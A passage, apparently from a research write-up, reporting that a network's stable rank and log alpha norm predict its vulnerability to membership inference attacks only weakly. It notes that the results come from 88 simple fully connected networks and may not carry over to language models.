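Stable rank predicted the AUC better than the accuracy gap did, but it was useless or misleading for the confident membership claims that matter most for privacy. On Volkert, networks with a higher stable rank had a lower TPR at the strict threshold. The log alpha norm did better there, but its correlations were only moderate.

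Preen and Smith think that stable rank worked partly because larger matrices tend to have a higher stable rank, so it may mostly have measured the size of the network. Size would be a poor guide for language models, where LiRA's AUC did not rise steadily with size. All 88 networks were also simple and fully connected, and they were trained for 100 passes with no measures against overfitting except weight decay in some of them. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a language model trained for one pass, and a weight matrix cannot show which texts the model trained on.
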